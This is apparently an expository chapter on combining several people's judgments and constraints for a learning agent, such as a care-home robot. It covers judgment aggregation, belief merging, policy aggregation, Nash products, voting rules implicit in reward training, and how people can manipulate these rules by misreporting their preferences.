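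Each of the conditions can be relaxed, and some of the resulting methods suit a learning agent better than others.

#### Profiles that rarely conflict

Universal domain requires the rule to handle any combination of views, but people's real views may follow a pattern. List describes a pattern called *unidimensional alignment*, in which the people can be lined up so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all to one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of people, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every proposition, so its judgments are as consistent as that person's.

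Carers who differ only in strictness would fit this pattern. The strictest might permit only the intercom, the next the intercom and the camera, and the most relaxed all three. Ana, Ben and Chloe do not fit it. Only Ben permits entry, only Ana forbids the camera, and only Chloe insists on a report, so all three would have to be at an end of the line, which has only two ends.

A weaker pattern, *value restriction*, is also enough. It requires every minimal inconsistent set to contain two propositions that nobody accepts together. For example, if no carer forbids both entry and the camera, a majority cannot ban all three methods. A program can check the learned constraints for either pattern, but a few wrongly inferred bans can break it, and so can adding another person to the group.

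The designer may be able to create agreement by adding an option that everyone permits, such as calling a nurse. No quota could then ban every option. List notes that when people's sets of permitted options always overlap, the rule that permits only what everyone permits satisfies all the other conditions. That rule might still leave the robot very little to do, which is the near-emptiness problem again.

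#### Leaving some questions open

The group could give up completeness and make no judgment on some propositions. If *k* is the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set, a rule that accepts only propositions that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the group support is always consistent. In the court, this threshold is more than two thirds, so all three judges would have to agree, and they would decide nothing.

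A robot outside a bedroom door needs a default for actions the vote leaves undecided. If it treats them as forbidden, the total ban returns, because Eva, Farid and Grace would leave all three methods undecided. If it treats them as permitted, the result is the same as under the prohibition quota, with the same lack of protection. An incomplete result is therefore useful mainly if the robot can ask somebody about the undecided actions before it acts.

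Requiring the group to accept everything that follows from its judgments removes most of the benefit. List reports that, on well-connected agendas, the other conditions then allow only *oligarchies*, in which the group accepts exactly what every member of some fixed subgroup accepts. If the subgroup includes everyone, any one person can block any judgment.

#### Deciding the premises first

Some propositions are reasons for others, and the group can vote on the reasons and derive the rest. In the court example, the court would vote on the two conditions and so find the defendant liable. The result is consistent as long as the reasons are logically independent, but it can contradict the conclusion that every member reached. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each thinks the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger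 is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

If premises come first, the employees give up their pay rise although all three of them oppose it.

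Voting on premises is also harder when a robot learns from behaviour, because recordings show people's conclusions but not their reasons. Ana's recordings suggest that the robot should stay out, but they don't show whether she thinks entry is intrusive, unsafe or merely unnecessary. The designer would have to interview the demonstrators to find out. That would be worthwhile for a factual premise, such as whether the robot can pass the bed safely, because the majority's view is some evidence of the right answer.

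If the propositions don't divide naturally into premises and conclusions, the designer can choose another order for them. The group votes on each in turn, and earlier decisions override later majorities that contradict them. For Eva, Farid and Grace, the first two votes forbid two methods, so the robot must use the one voted on last. Whoever sets the order therefore decides how the robot checks on the resident. Dietrich and List prove that the order makes no difference only when the corresponding simultaneous vote would have been rational.

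#### Giving one person authority

The designer can also drop the anonymity requirement. List and Pettit suggest giving one person the power to decide only when the vote produces a contradiction, perhaps with a right of appeal. List and Puppe call it a degenerate solution when one person always decides a particular proposition. That judgment seems too harsh for a care home, where the resident has a much stronger claim than any member of staff to decide whether the robot may film in the bedroom. The rest of the agenda must still be consistent with the resident's decision, so the designer should set that decision as an integrity constraint before the others vote.

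### How merging operators escape

Merging operators avoid the theorems by giving up independence, which List considers the most promising approach. They evaluate each plan as a whole, so their result for one feature can depend on people's views about the others.

For example, the rule that returns the plans with the most supporters returns 001 for Ana, Ben and Chloe, which keeps the camera off. Suppose Chloe then adopts Ben's acceptable set, and so also wants the robot to enter without reporting. The rule now returns 100 and 110, so the robot may film, even though nobody has changed their mind about filming. Ana's objection kept the camera off only while Chloe agreed with her about the rest of the plan. The sum rule does better here because it keeps the camera off both before and after Chloe's change of mind.

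Whether to give up independence depends partly on how closely the propositions are connected. When a task requires at least one of three actions, it makes sense for the decision about the third to depend on the other two. But independence has a practical advantage. Mongin explains that it prevents anyone from changing the group's judgment on one proposition by adding or removing others on the agenda. Distance rules lack this protection, as the designer who described the camera with two features found. They are also easier to manipulate by misreporting, which a later section covers.

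#### Merging first or voting first

A designer who has everyone's acceptable sets but needs answers to particular questions can either merge the sets and read the answers off the result, or work out each person's answers and then hold a vote on each question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a comparison of these two methods by Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, in which people can abstain on any question that their own set does not settle.

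When the agenda does not cover every possibility, the result of an operator that satisfies the IC postulates can be incompatible with the result of a vote that respects majorities, or even one that respects only unanimous judgments.

The care home is an example of the second kind. When the robot has to enter, GMax returns only 101, which breaks the limit all three people share against entering and reporting on the same evening. Voting first would have preserved that limit only if the designer had put it on the agenda.

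Allowing abstentions can change the result of a vote too. Ben and Chloe say yes when asked whether the robot *may* film, and they outvote Ana. When asked whether it *should* film, they abstain, and Ana's objection is the only vote.

The order also matters when new information arrives. The designer can update each person's judgments and combine them again, or update only the combined result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dietrich and List (2024) studied when these two procedures agree and found another impossibility theorem. For a robot that keeps learning, this is a reason to store each person's acceptable set and merge the sets again after an update, because merging loses information.

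### Rankings bring the impossibility back

An acceptable set doesn't show how much Ana minds the camera compared with the visit. Learning a ranking of plans from each person is a natural improvement, but combining rankings is subject to another impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. Dietrich and List derive a version of Arrow's theorem from their own by treating "*x* is preferable to *y*" as a proposition on the agenda.

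Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez (2016), in *Impossibility in Belief Merging*, carry Arrow's theorem over to merging. They replace each person's base with a richer *epistemic state*, which can be a ranking of all the possibilities. The operator produces a ranking for the group and returns the best plans that the integrity constraint allows. They then consider three conditions, which in terms of plans are:

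- *Standard domain*: each person can rank any three plans in any order, including ties.
- *Pareto*: if everyone ranks one plan strictly above another, so does the group.
- *Independence*: the group's ranking of two plans depends only on how each person ranks those two.

Any operator that satisfies all three has a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences between plans are always shared by the group. This dictatorship is slightly weaker than the earlier kind, because other people may still decide between plans that the dictator ranks equally.

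Plain acceptable sets avoid this theorem because they contain too little information. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez prove that, with two yes/no features, operators that work on formulas alone cannot satisfy the standard domain condition. Two such features give four plans, which have only 15 non-empty subsets, and these cannot generate every ranking of every three plans. The theorem does apply when the designer records how much people mind each plan, but the designer can again give up independence. The sum and maximum operators for rankings do this while satisfying the other two conditions, and they have no dictator.

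The sum operator gives each plan points for its position in each person's ranking. Suppose one carer prefers entry to the camera, another prefers the reverse, and the program has also inferred where each ranks the intercom.

| | First carer's ranking | Second carer's ranking | Points: entry | Points: camera | Points: intercom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First inference | entry, camera, intercom | camera, intercom, entry | 2 | **3** | 1 |
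| Second inference | entry, intercom, camera | camera, entry, intercom | **3** | 2 | 1 |

Neither carer changes their preference between entry and the camera, and the intercom never wins. But changing the intercom's rank makes the robot enter the room instead of using the camera. If the carers never used the intercom in their recordings, the program's estimate of where they would rank it may be little better than a guess. A designer who merges learned rankings this way should check whether changing the least certain positions changes the winner.

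## Merging over whole policies

The merging rules so far choose a plan for a single evening. But the robot works every evening, and a policy can vary its behaviour by rota or at random. This helps when people only limit how often something happens. If Ana tolerates the robot in the room on up to two evenings a week and Ben wants it there on at least two, a rota with exactly two such evenings satisfies them both, while repeating the same plan every evening does not.

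When the conflict remains, people can take turns. Eva, Farid and Grace each permit a different way to check on the resident, so the agent could use each person's method every third evening. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) formalises this idea by giving each person an equal share of the decision probability, on the grounds that having a say is valuable whatever reward it produces.

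Rolling a die each evening would, on average, use each method as often as a rota does, but Eva would have a 1.7% chance of going without her method for any given ten evenings in a row. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) distinguishes between scoring each run of a policy separately and scoring its averages over many runs, and considers averages more suitable when results accumulate across runs. Averaged over many evenings, the rota gives each person a third of what they want, though on any single evening it gives one person everything and the other two nothing.

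### Policies as points in a shape

If the robot is always in the same state and has three actions, a policy's occupancy measure (how often it visits each pair of state and action) is the share of evenings on which it takes each action. Let *x*₁ be the share for entering, *x*₂ for the camera and *x*₃ for the intercom. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so the possible policies form a triangle. Each corner is a policy that always uses one method. The centre is the *uniform policy*, which uses each method a third of the time. The side opposite the "always enter" corner contains the policies that never enter.

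With several states, the robot must also leave each state as often as it arrives there. For long-run averages, this means that

Σₐ *d*(*s*, *a*) = Σ over *s*′ and *a*′ of *P*(*s* given *s*′, *a*′) · *d*(*s*′, *a*′), for every state *s*

where *P* is the probability of moving to *s* after taking action *a*′ in state *s*′. These conditions are all linear, so the possible measures form a body with flat faces and no dents, called the *occupancy polytope*. Each point in it gives a policy, because dividing *d*(*s*, *a*) by the total for state *s* gives the probability of taking action *a* there.

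A limit on frequency cuts a piece off the polytope. "Enter on at most 30% of evenings" removes the corner where *x*₁ is above 0.3, which is 49% of the triangle's area. If a policy satisfies everyone's frequency limits, linear programming can find it. An absolute ban on entry leaves only one side of the triangle, which causes trouble for methods that measure area because a side has none.

### Why learned rewards do not add up

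In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) object to merging people's aims by adding their learned rewards and finding the policy with the highest total. They argue that a person's best policy does not fix the scale of their reward. If a reward *R* explains someone's choice of policy, so does *aR* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*.

Suppose Eva's learned reward is 1 for entering, Farid's is 1 for the camera and Grace's is 1 for the intercom, with 0 for everything else. Every policy then has the same total. If the program had set Eva's reward for entering to 2 instead, her best policy would be unchanged, but the highest total would come from entering every evening.

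In models such as Scobee and Sastry's, where people choose better behaviour with higher probability, the scale of the reward reflects how consistently someone behaves. Adding the rewards would therefore give a consistent demonstrator more influence than an erratic one. Rescaling everyone's returns to run from 0 to 1 would instead make a mild preference count as much as a serious objection.

Alamdari and colleagues use only the order in which each person ranks the policies. There are too many policies to list, since their test problem, with 243 states and six actions, has about 10¹⁸⁹ deterministic policies alone. They therefore define a policy's rank for a person, written *F*, as the share of the polytope's volume made up of policies that the person likes no better. A rank of 0.8 means that the policy is at least as good for that person as 80% of all policies. The four methods below all use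 these ranks.

### Giving everyone a share of the vetoes

The *proportional veto core* gives any share of the people the power to veto the same share of the policies. The procedure for *n* people has four steps:

1. Start with the whole polytope.
2. Let one person remove the policies they like least, up to slightly less than 1/*n* of the original volume.
3. Let each of the others in turn do the same with what remains.
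4. From the region that survives, choose the policy with the highest total return.

Each removal takes 1/*n* − ε/(*n* + 1) of the original volume, where ε is a small number, so some of the volume always remains after *n* removals. Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues (2024) proved that this works under very weak assumptions. *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core*, their paper, addresses a different problem, in which many parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

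The guarantee grows with the size of the group. If 70% of people have identical preferences, they get a policy in their top 30%. Among *n* people, someone whose preferences no one else shares is guaranteed only a policy they rank above about 1/*n* of the other policies.

For Eva, Farid and Grace, the order of the vetoes matters. If Eva goes first and Grace last, the robot enters on 18% of evenings, uses the camera on 24% and uses the intercom, Grace's method, on 58%. The last person benefits because her veto leaves only a small part of the remaining region, the part she likes best. The uniform policy is also in the core, so a designer who uses this procedure should at least draw the order at random.

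### Quantile fairness

*Quantile fairness* aims to give everyone a policy that they rank above as large a share of the others as possible. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always has a rank of at least

((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ − 1)

for everybody, where ℓ is the number of state-action pairs. This share falls as ℓ grows but never drops below 1/*e*, about 37%, and it does not depend on the number of people.

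The proof uses the polytope's *centroid*, or balance point. By Grünbaum's inequality, any flat cut through the centroid leaves at least that share of the volume on each side. The policies that a person likes exactly as much as the centroid form such a cut, so the policies they like less fill at least that share.

The centroid does not depend on what anyone wants, and a much better policy may exist. To find it, the program picks a rank *q* and computes the return each person needs to reach that rank. It then uses linear programming to check whether any policy gives everyone the return they need. If one does, the program tries a higher *q*. Otherwise, it tries a lower one.

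#### Wanting and forbidding

In the triangle, Eva ranks the uniform policy above every policy that enters less than a third of the time. Those policies fill 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9 of the area. Farid and Grace each rank the uniform policy above an equal share, made up of the policies that use their own method less than a third of the time. No policy does better for all three people, because every policy uses at least one method on a third of the evenings or less.

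Suppose instead that each person forbids one method and doesn't mind the other two. Eva forbids entry, Farid the camera and Grace the intercom. Eva then ranks the uniform policy above only those that enter more than a third of the time, which fill (2/3)² = 4/9 of the area. The robot behaves as before, but everyone ranks its policy lower. The 4/9 share is exactly the guarantee for ℓ = 3.

Alamdari and colleagues give an example meant to show that the guarantee cannot be improved, but the rewards printed in it match the case where everyone wants a different action. They then calculate the share of policies that the worst-off person prefers to the chosen one, which is 4/9 for three actions, when they should calculate the share that person ranks below it, which is 5/9. The theorem is still correct, because if each person forbids a different action, any policy must take somebody's forbidden action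 at least 1/ℓ of the time, and that person cannot rank the policy above the bound.

### Approval and Borda

Under *approval*, each person approves every policy whose rank for them is at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. This resembles the largest-quota rule for plans. When α is at most 1/*e*, the problem is easy because some policy has everybody's approval.

At α = 1, people approve only their very best policies, and finding the policy with the most approvals is *NP-hard*, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Alamdari and colleagues show this by constructing, for each pair of people who conflict, a state where the two want different actions. Finding the policy with the most approvals then amounts to finding the largest group without a conflicting pair, which is known to be hard. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can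 guarantee even about 1/√*n* of the highest possible number of approvals. Finding the exact winner is also NP-hard for any α above 7/8.

The *Borda* rule adds up everyone's ranks and picks the policy with the highest total. Nobody has settled how hard that policy is to find, though Alamdari and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard too. It becomes tractable if, at the winning policy, further gains in return would raise each person's rank by less and less. A policy that is quantile fair at level *q* achieves at least *q* times the best possible Borda total.

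The table shows all four methods applied to the three-action example. Where it gives three figures, they are the shares of evenings for entry, camera and intercom.

| Method | Each person wants a different action | Each person forbids a different action |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto, Grace last | 18%, 24%, 58% | 42%, 39%, 18% |
| Highest quantile | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Approval, α = 90% | one action at least 68% of the time | one action at least 90% of the time |
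| Borda | 33%, 33%, 33% | one action always |

Borda divides the evenings among people who want different things, but when they forbid different things, it picks a policy that always breaks the same person's constraint. This happens because a person ranks a policy much higher if it never takes the action they forbid. The chosen policy gets the best possible rank from two people and the worst from the third, for a total of 2, whereas the uniform policy totals only 4/3.

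The methods also give minorities very different amounts of influence. Suppose 99 people want the robot to enter and one wants it to stay out, with no other options. The robot enters on 99% of evenings under the proportional veto, on half of them under quantile fairness, and on all of them under Borda. A designer who thinks quantile fairness gives the one person too much influence and Borda gives them too little has a reason to prefer the proportional veto.

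### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested these methods on a simulated inspector who can monitor at most one of five warehouses at a time. Each warehouse is normal, at risk or having an incident, and unmonitored ones tend to get worse. Each person cares about certain warehouses and loses reward when an incident occurs there. They gave people's penalties different scales, then estimated the ranks from 500,000 random policies.

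One version of the experiment had five people who each cared about a different warehouse, and another had ten people who each cared about a random selection of warehouses. The *Gini index* measures inequality between people's returns, so lower is more equal. *Nash welfare* is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* people's returns, and higher is better. Both use returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

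| Method | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Highest minimum reward | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, α = 80% | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, α = 90% | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | **0.536** | 0.103 | **0.680** |
| Highest quantile | **0.019** | **0.536** | **0.063** | 0.647 |

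Maximising the total reward almost ignored one person. The highest quantile gave the most equal results but slightly reduced Nash welfare in the larger group. Despite the hardness results, each rule ran in under ten minutes.

The experiment shows convincingly that adding rewards on arbitrary scales goes wrong. It provides less evidence on whether ranks beat a sum of rescaled rewards, because the two welfare rules in the comparison used raw rewards. The simulated people were also sharing an inspector's attention, which is easy to divide, and none of them had a limit that a single visit would break.

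### Volume is not moral weight

These methods handle prohibitions poorly because they measure what someone deserves as a share of the volume. Suppose Eva forbids the robot's entry and cares about nothing else. With a third of the vetoes, she can remove every policy in which the robot enters on more than 42% of evenings. In a group of ten, her share guarantees only a cap of 68%, and in a group of a hundred, 90%. She would need to veto 81% of the triangle to cap entry at 10% of evenings, and all of it to ban entry outright.

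The volume also depends on how the designer describes the actions. Splitting the camera action into low-resolution and high-resolution versions raises a policy that enters a third of the time from the 56th to the 70th percentile for someone who wants entry, even though neither that person nor the robot has changed.

Chaudhury and colleagues note that their definition works with any finite measure, not only volume. A designer could therefore give little weight to policies that often break a grave limit, so that one person's share of the vetoes covers more of them. Unequal veto shares would also work if they add up to less than the whole. But with either change the designer must decide which limits are grave, and it is then simpler to add those limits as integrity constraints and divide the vetoes over the remaining policies.

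#### Breaking everyone's limit some of the time

When each of the three people forbids a different method, the robot breaks exactly one person's limit every evening, whichever method it uses. Randomising spreads the breaches among the three people without reducing the total. Quantile fairness leads to a uniform policy, which breaks each person's limit on a third of evenings. If the limits are absolute, this policy satisfies nobody, while always entering satisfies Farid and Grace completely.

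Spreading the breaches is fair for limits on things such as noise, where one bad evening out of three is much better than three bad evenings. Spreading them is hard to defend for a ban on filming a resident being washed, because obeying the ban on the other two evenings does not restore the resident's privacy. The designer should therefore record whether each limit restricts how often something happens or applies to every occasion, and use averages only for the first kind. Some conflicts leave no policy that every group can accept, and a later section discusses them.

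### Multiplying instead of adding

The *Nash product* multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them. Doubling the scale of Eva's reward doubles every product, so the same policy wins. The method still needs an agreed zero point for each person, because adding a constant to someone's reward can change the result.

If Eva, Farid and Grace each want a different method, the product *x*₁ · *x*₂ · *x*₃ is highest for the uniform policy. If two people want entry and one wants the camera, maximising the product makes the robot enter on two thirds of evenings, whereas maximising the sum makes it enter every evening. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compares the two approaches in simulation. Under a randomised policy that maximised the Nash product, no group ever had reason to break away with its share of the probability. Under the policy with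 the highest sum, groups had more reason to do so as the simulated people's preferences grew stronger.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which rule people find more reasonable. They asked Americans to choose the "best compromise" between three health proposals that affected three equally large groups. In one example, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

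| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | **132,651** |

In scenarios where the two rules disagreed, 116 of 216 responses matched the Nash product and 37 matched the sum. When participants also saw charts, between 145 and 165 responses matched the Nash product and between 24 and 38 matched the sum. The charts probably helped people understand the task. In scenarios where both rules agreed on the best proposal, participants without charts chose it in only 56 of 132 responses, not far above the 44 expected from guessing.

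This is good evidence that people dislike compromises that leave one group with almost nothing, but weak evidence about constraints, because every proposal benefited everyone and none broke a prohibition. If Eva, Farid and Grace each forbid a different method, multiplying their average returns again gives the uniform policy, which breaks all three limits. A good compromise may also be morally wrong. Malter and Metcalfe asked about morality directly in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, and in one scenario over 80% of participants judged the outcome of Nash's bargaining theory immoral.

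### The merging hidden in reward training

Developers of language models also merge people's judgments, often without treating it as merging. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, annotators compare pairs of responses. Developers fit a reward function *r* to predict the annotators' choices, then train the model to earn high reward. The usual *Bradley–Terry* method assumes that an annotator prefers response *y* to response *z* with probability σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1.

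Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this amounts to a Borda count. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. With enough data and no restriction on the reward, the best fit satisfies

Borda(*y*) = the average over *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))

The right-hand side grows with *r*(*y*), so responses with higher Borda scores get higher rewards. Some developers first replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice. That produces a different rule, *Copeland*, which ranks responses by how many other responses they beat by majority vote.

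Suppose 51 of 100 annotators rank a full answer first, a cautious answer second and a refusal last. The other 49 rank the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last.

| Response | Borda score | Pairwise contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 51% | **2** |
| Cautious answer | **74.5%** | 1 |
| Refusal | 24.5% | 0 |

A seemingly technical choice about how to prepare the data therefore determines whether the model learns the compromise or the narrow majority's preference. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) make that choice explicit in *Differential Voting* by designing training objectives that correspond to different voting rules. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every such objective contains a collective decision rule, whether or not anyone chose it.

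Halpern and colleagues describe two failures that matter particularly for limits. First, adding near-copies of a response can change the rewards of the others, much as splitting the camera into two versions changes the volumes above. Second, when the reward has a restricted form, such as a weighted sum of fixed features, it can rank two responses in the opposite order from the one every annotator prefers, so a limit that everybody shares could be lost. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a partial remedy by Hollender and Kraiczy, which restores unanimous preferences by reweighting the training objective.

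Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. If half the annotators consider a response intolerable and the other half strongly prefer it, the votes split evenly, just as they would if nobody minded either way. With one comparison per annotator, no training method can tell these populations apart. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each annotator can be enough under mild conditions, so developers should record which annotator made each judgment.

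Another approach is to learn a separate scoring rule for each person and merge the rules. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that score each item by a weighted sum of its features. If 60% of people hold one set of weights and 40% hold exactly the opposite, averaging the weights always reproduces the majority's ranking. The paper's *angular mean* instead treats each set of weights as a direction and picks the direction with the smallest total squared angle to everyone's directions. In this example, it agrees with the majority on 60% of comparisons and with the minority on the other 40%.

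Every group provably gets at least its proportional share of agreement in the long run, provided that the items are spread evenly in all directions. On three real datasets, people agreed so much that every rule did well, and the angular mean had an advantage only on data selected for more disagreement. However, the guarantee covers how many comparisons a group wins, not which ones, so a 40% minority could get its full share and still lose every comparison that involves the thing it forbids.

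## Manipulation and computing cost

Suppose the home requires the robot to check on the resident, either by entering or by filming from the doorway. As an earlier section showed, the sum rule then returns a four-way tie between 010, 011, 100 and 101. Entering is worth more points than filming, so the robot enters. Chloe wants it to stay out and doesn't mind the camera either way. If she pretends to insist on filming by demonstrating only 011, both plans with entry move one feature further from her set and drop out of the tie. The robot then stays outside and films.

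Ben can exaggerate in the opposite direction by never using the camera, even though he doesn't mind it either. If Chloe is honest, his exaggeration leaves only plans 100 and 101. If both exaggerate, the original four plans tie again and the robot enters, as it would have if both had been honest. But the program now infers a false conflict, in which Ben forbids filming and Chloe demands it.

### What counts as a gain

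Everaere and colleagues call an operator *strategy-proof* if nobody can ever improve the merged set from their own point of view by reporting a false acceptable set. A person whose true set is *K* can manipulate the operator if some false set *K*′ gives

*i*(*K*, Δ(*E* ⊔ {*K*′}, μ)) > *i*(*K*, Δ(*E* ⊔ {*K*}, μ))

where *E* contains everyone else's sets and *i* measures how satisfied the person is with the result. The definition assumes that the liar knows the rule and everybody else's sets. Everaere and colleagues use three main measures of satisfaction:

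- The *weak drastic index* is 1 if the person accepts at least one merged plan, and 0 otherwise.
- The *strong drastic index* is 1 if the person accepts every merged plan, and 0 otherwise.
- The *probabilistic index* is the share of merged plans that the person accepts.

The strong index seems to fit constraints best because it protects the person whichever merged plan the robot chooses. Chloe's lie raises only the probabilistic index, from ¼ to ½.

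Everaere and colleagues illustrate manipulation with three friends planning a holiday. Each option is three digits that show, in order, whether the holiday is long, includes the seaside and includes the mountains. Marie accepts 000, 001 and 111, Alain accepts 001 and 110, and Pierre accepts 000 and 110. Marie considers hiding that she accepts 111, a long holiday with both the seaside and the mountains.

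| Holiday | Marie, honest | Marie, lying | Alain | Pierre | Total, honest | Total, lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | **1** |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** | **1** |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 2 |
| 111 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The four holidays left out of the table have totals of at least 3. If Marie is honest, the sum rule returns 000, 001 and 110, and the friends may end up on 110, a long seaside holiday that she rejects. That holiday does well partly because it differs from 111 in only one feature. If she hides 111, the distance from 110 to her set grows, and the rule no longer selects it. She accepts both remaining holidays, so her strong index rises from 0 to 1 and her probabilistic index from ⅔ to 1. She loses nothing by lying, since 111 would not have won if she had been honest.

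### Which rules resist lying

The lie works because Hamming distance lets Marie push a rejected plan further away. The *drastic distance* is 0 for identical plans and 1 for all others, so an honest report already puts every plan she rejects as far away as possible and every plan she accepts as close as possible, and lying can't give her more influence. Everaere and colleagues prove that merging with this distance is strategy-proof on all three indexes, however the rule combines people's distances. The largest-quota rule is one example, and they prove the same for fixed quotas in *Disjunctive Merging*.

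| Rule | When it is strategy-proof |
|---|---|
| Fixed quota, largest quota | always, on all three indexes |
| Sum, Hamming distance | if the liar accepts exactly one plan; on the drastic indexes, also with two people and no integrity constraint |
| Gmin, Hamming distance | if everyone accepts exactly one plan; on the drastic indexes, also with two people and no integrity constraint |
| GMax, Hamming distance | only on the strong index, with two people, no integrity constraint and a liar who accepts exactly one plan |
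| All maximal consistent subsets, one formula per person | always on the drastic indexes; on the probabilistic index, only with two people |
| Largest consistent subsets of everyone's separate formulas | on none of the three, even with two people who each accept one plan |

GMax does badly because it tries to leave nobody far from the result, which rewards people for sounding extreme. If one carer accepts only 000 and another only 011, GMax returns the two halfway plans, 001 and 010. If the first carer instead claims to accept only 100, the halfway point shifts and GMax returns six plans, including 000, the one that carer actually accepts.

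A rule that fails these tests may still be safe from manipulation in a particular case. For example, no false report helps Ana, Ben or Chloe under the sum rule when there is no integrity constraint.

The good results for quotas depend on each person being equally happy with every plan they accept and equally unhappy with the rest. Suppose the robot must enter, and Ben accepts filming but slightly prefers the camera off. The largest-quota rule returns 100 and 110, and the robot chooses 110, the plan with filming. If Ben acts as though he forbids filming, the rule returns only 100, which he prefers.

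People may also care how badly a plan fails them. Everaere and colleagues consider a fourth measure, the *Dalal index*, which rises as the nearest merged plan gets closer to one the person accepts. None of the operators they tested is strategy-proof on this index, even when there are only two people and each accepts only one plan. With no integrity constraint, the largest-quota rule returns 001, which breaks both of Ben's limits. If he pretends to accept 000, it ties with 001, and the robot may choose 000, which breaks only one of his limits.

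### What independence was protecting

Merging operators are easier to manipulate partly because they give up independence. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List call a voting rule manipulable if someone who disagrees with the group's answer to a question can change it by misstating their own judgments, possibly on other questions. They prove that, if people may hold any complete and consistent judgments, the only rules immune to this are those that are both independent and *monotonic*, meaning that extra support for a proposition never makes the group reject it. Under such a rule, only votes on a question affect its answer, and voting for the answer you want never hurts its chances.

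The court that votes on the premises first lacks this protection. If all the judges vote honestly, it finds the defendant liable, against Judge 3's view. If Judge 3 dishonestly votes against the premise that the defendant took the action in question, that premise fails and the court finds the defendant not liable, as Judge 3 wanted.

Dietrich and List then show that on a path-connected agenda, if the group's judgments must be complete and consistent and every open question can be decided either way, the only rules immune to manipulation are dictatorships. This result does not apply to the quota for prohibitions, and neither did the earlier theorem about dictatorships. The quota is independent and monotonic, so nobody can change the decision on one ban by lying about another.

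The largest-quota rule is strategy-proof on Everaere and colleagues' three indexes even though it violates independence. The two results are compatible because they use different definitions of a gain. When Ben pretends to accept 000, he gains on one question, since the robot no longer has to report, but he still doesn't fully accept any merged plan.

People who could manipulate the result do not always have a motive to do so. Dietrich and List point out that believing something is different from wanting the group to believe it. The owner of an oil company may accept that emissions cause warming but still want a committee to deny it, to keep taxes low. Similarly, a carer who wants to keep the robot out could pretend that the oxygen tube blocks its path, so even the factual questions that suit majority voting are open to strategic answers.

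### Exaggerating through behaviour

Pretending to accept a plan takes more effort in a demonstration than on a form, because Ben would have to do a whole evening round in a way he objects to. But Everaere and colleagues prove that claiming to accept more than you do never helps on their three indexes, for any of the distance-based rules. Claiming to accept less can help. For the sum rule and the two drastic indexes, they prove that anyone who can gain by lying can do so by reporting just one of the plans they really accept.

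For a demonstrator, that means doing the round the same way every time. Chloe never has to do anything she objects to, and each of her recordings is sincere. She misleads by leaving things out, and an honest carer with fixed habits would produce the same recordings. Exaggeration is therefore a more serious problem for learned constraints than the effort of faking a demonstration suggests.

To pretend convincingly, however, people have to give up something useful, though only while the program is learning from them. In Scobee and Sastry's model, with filming worth 1 point, each recording in which Ben gives up that point by leaving the camera off adds 1.31 to the evidence that he forbids filming. Each recording in which Chloe films adds only 0.31 to the evidence that she insists on it, because filming earns the point anyway.

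People adapt when they know someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found in two experiments that participants changed their demonstrations when they meant to teach a task rather than just do it. Standard inference algorithms learned better from the teaching demonstrations. The experiments show helpfulness, not deceit, but a person who can change a demonstration to make it clearer can presumably also change it to get their way.

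The best defence is probably to vary the tasks. If they include evenings when filming is useless or awkward, Chloe has to either keep filming for no visible reason or reveal that she doesn't need to. Everaere and colleagues note that others can expose someone who hides acceptable options if they know about one of them. Recordings made before anyone knew about the merging rule could also reveal hidden options.

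### Strategic feedback in reward training

Annotators who train language models have similar opportunities to manipulate the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* says they act strategically once they understand the aggregation rule, and notes that the Borda count implicit in standard training can reward misreporting. In the earlier example, 51 of 100 annotators preferred the full answer, but the cautious answer had the highest Borda score. If those 51 all falsely rank the cautious answer last, its score falls from 74.5% to 49% and the full answer wins with 51%.

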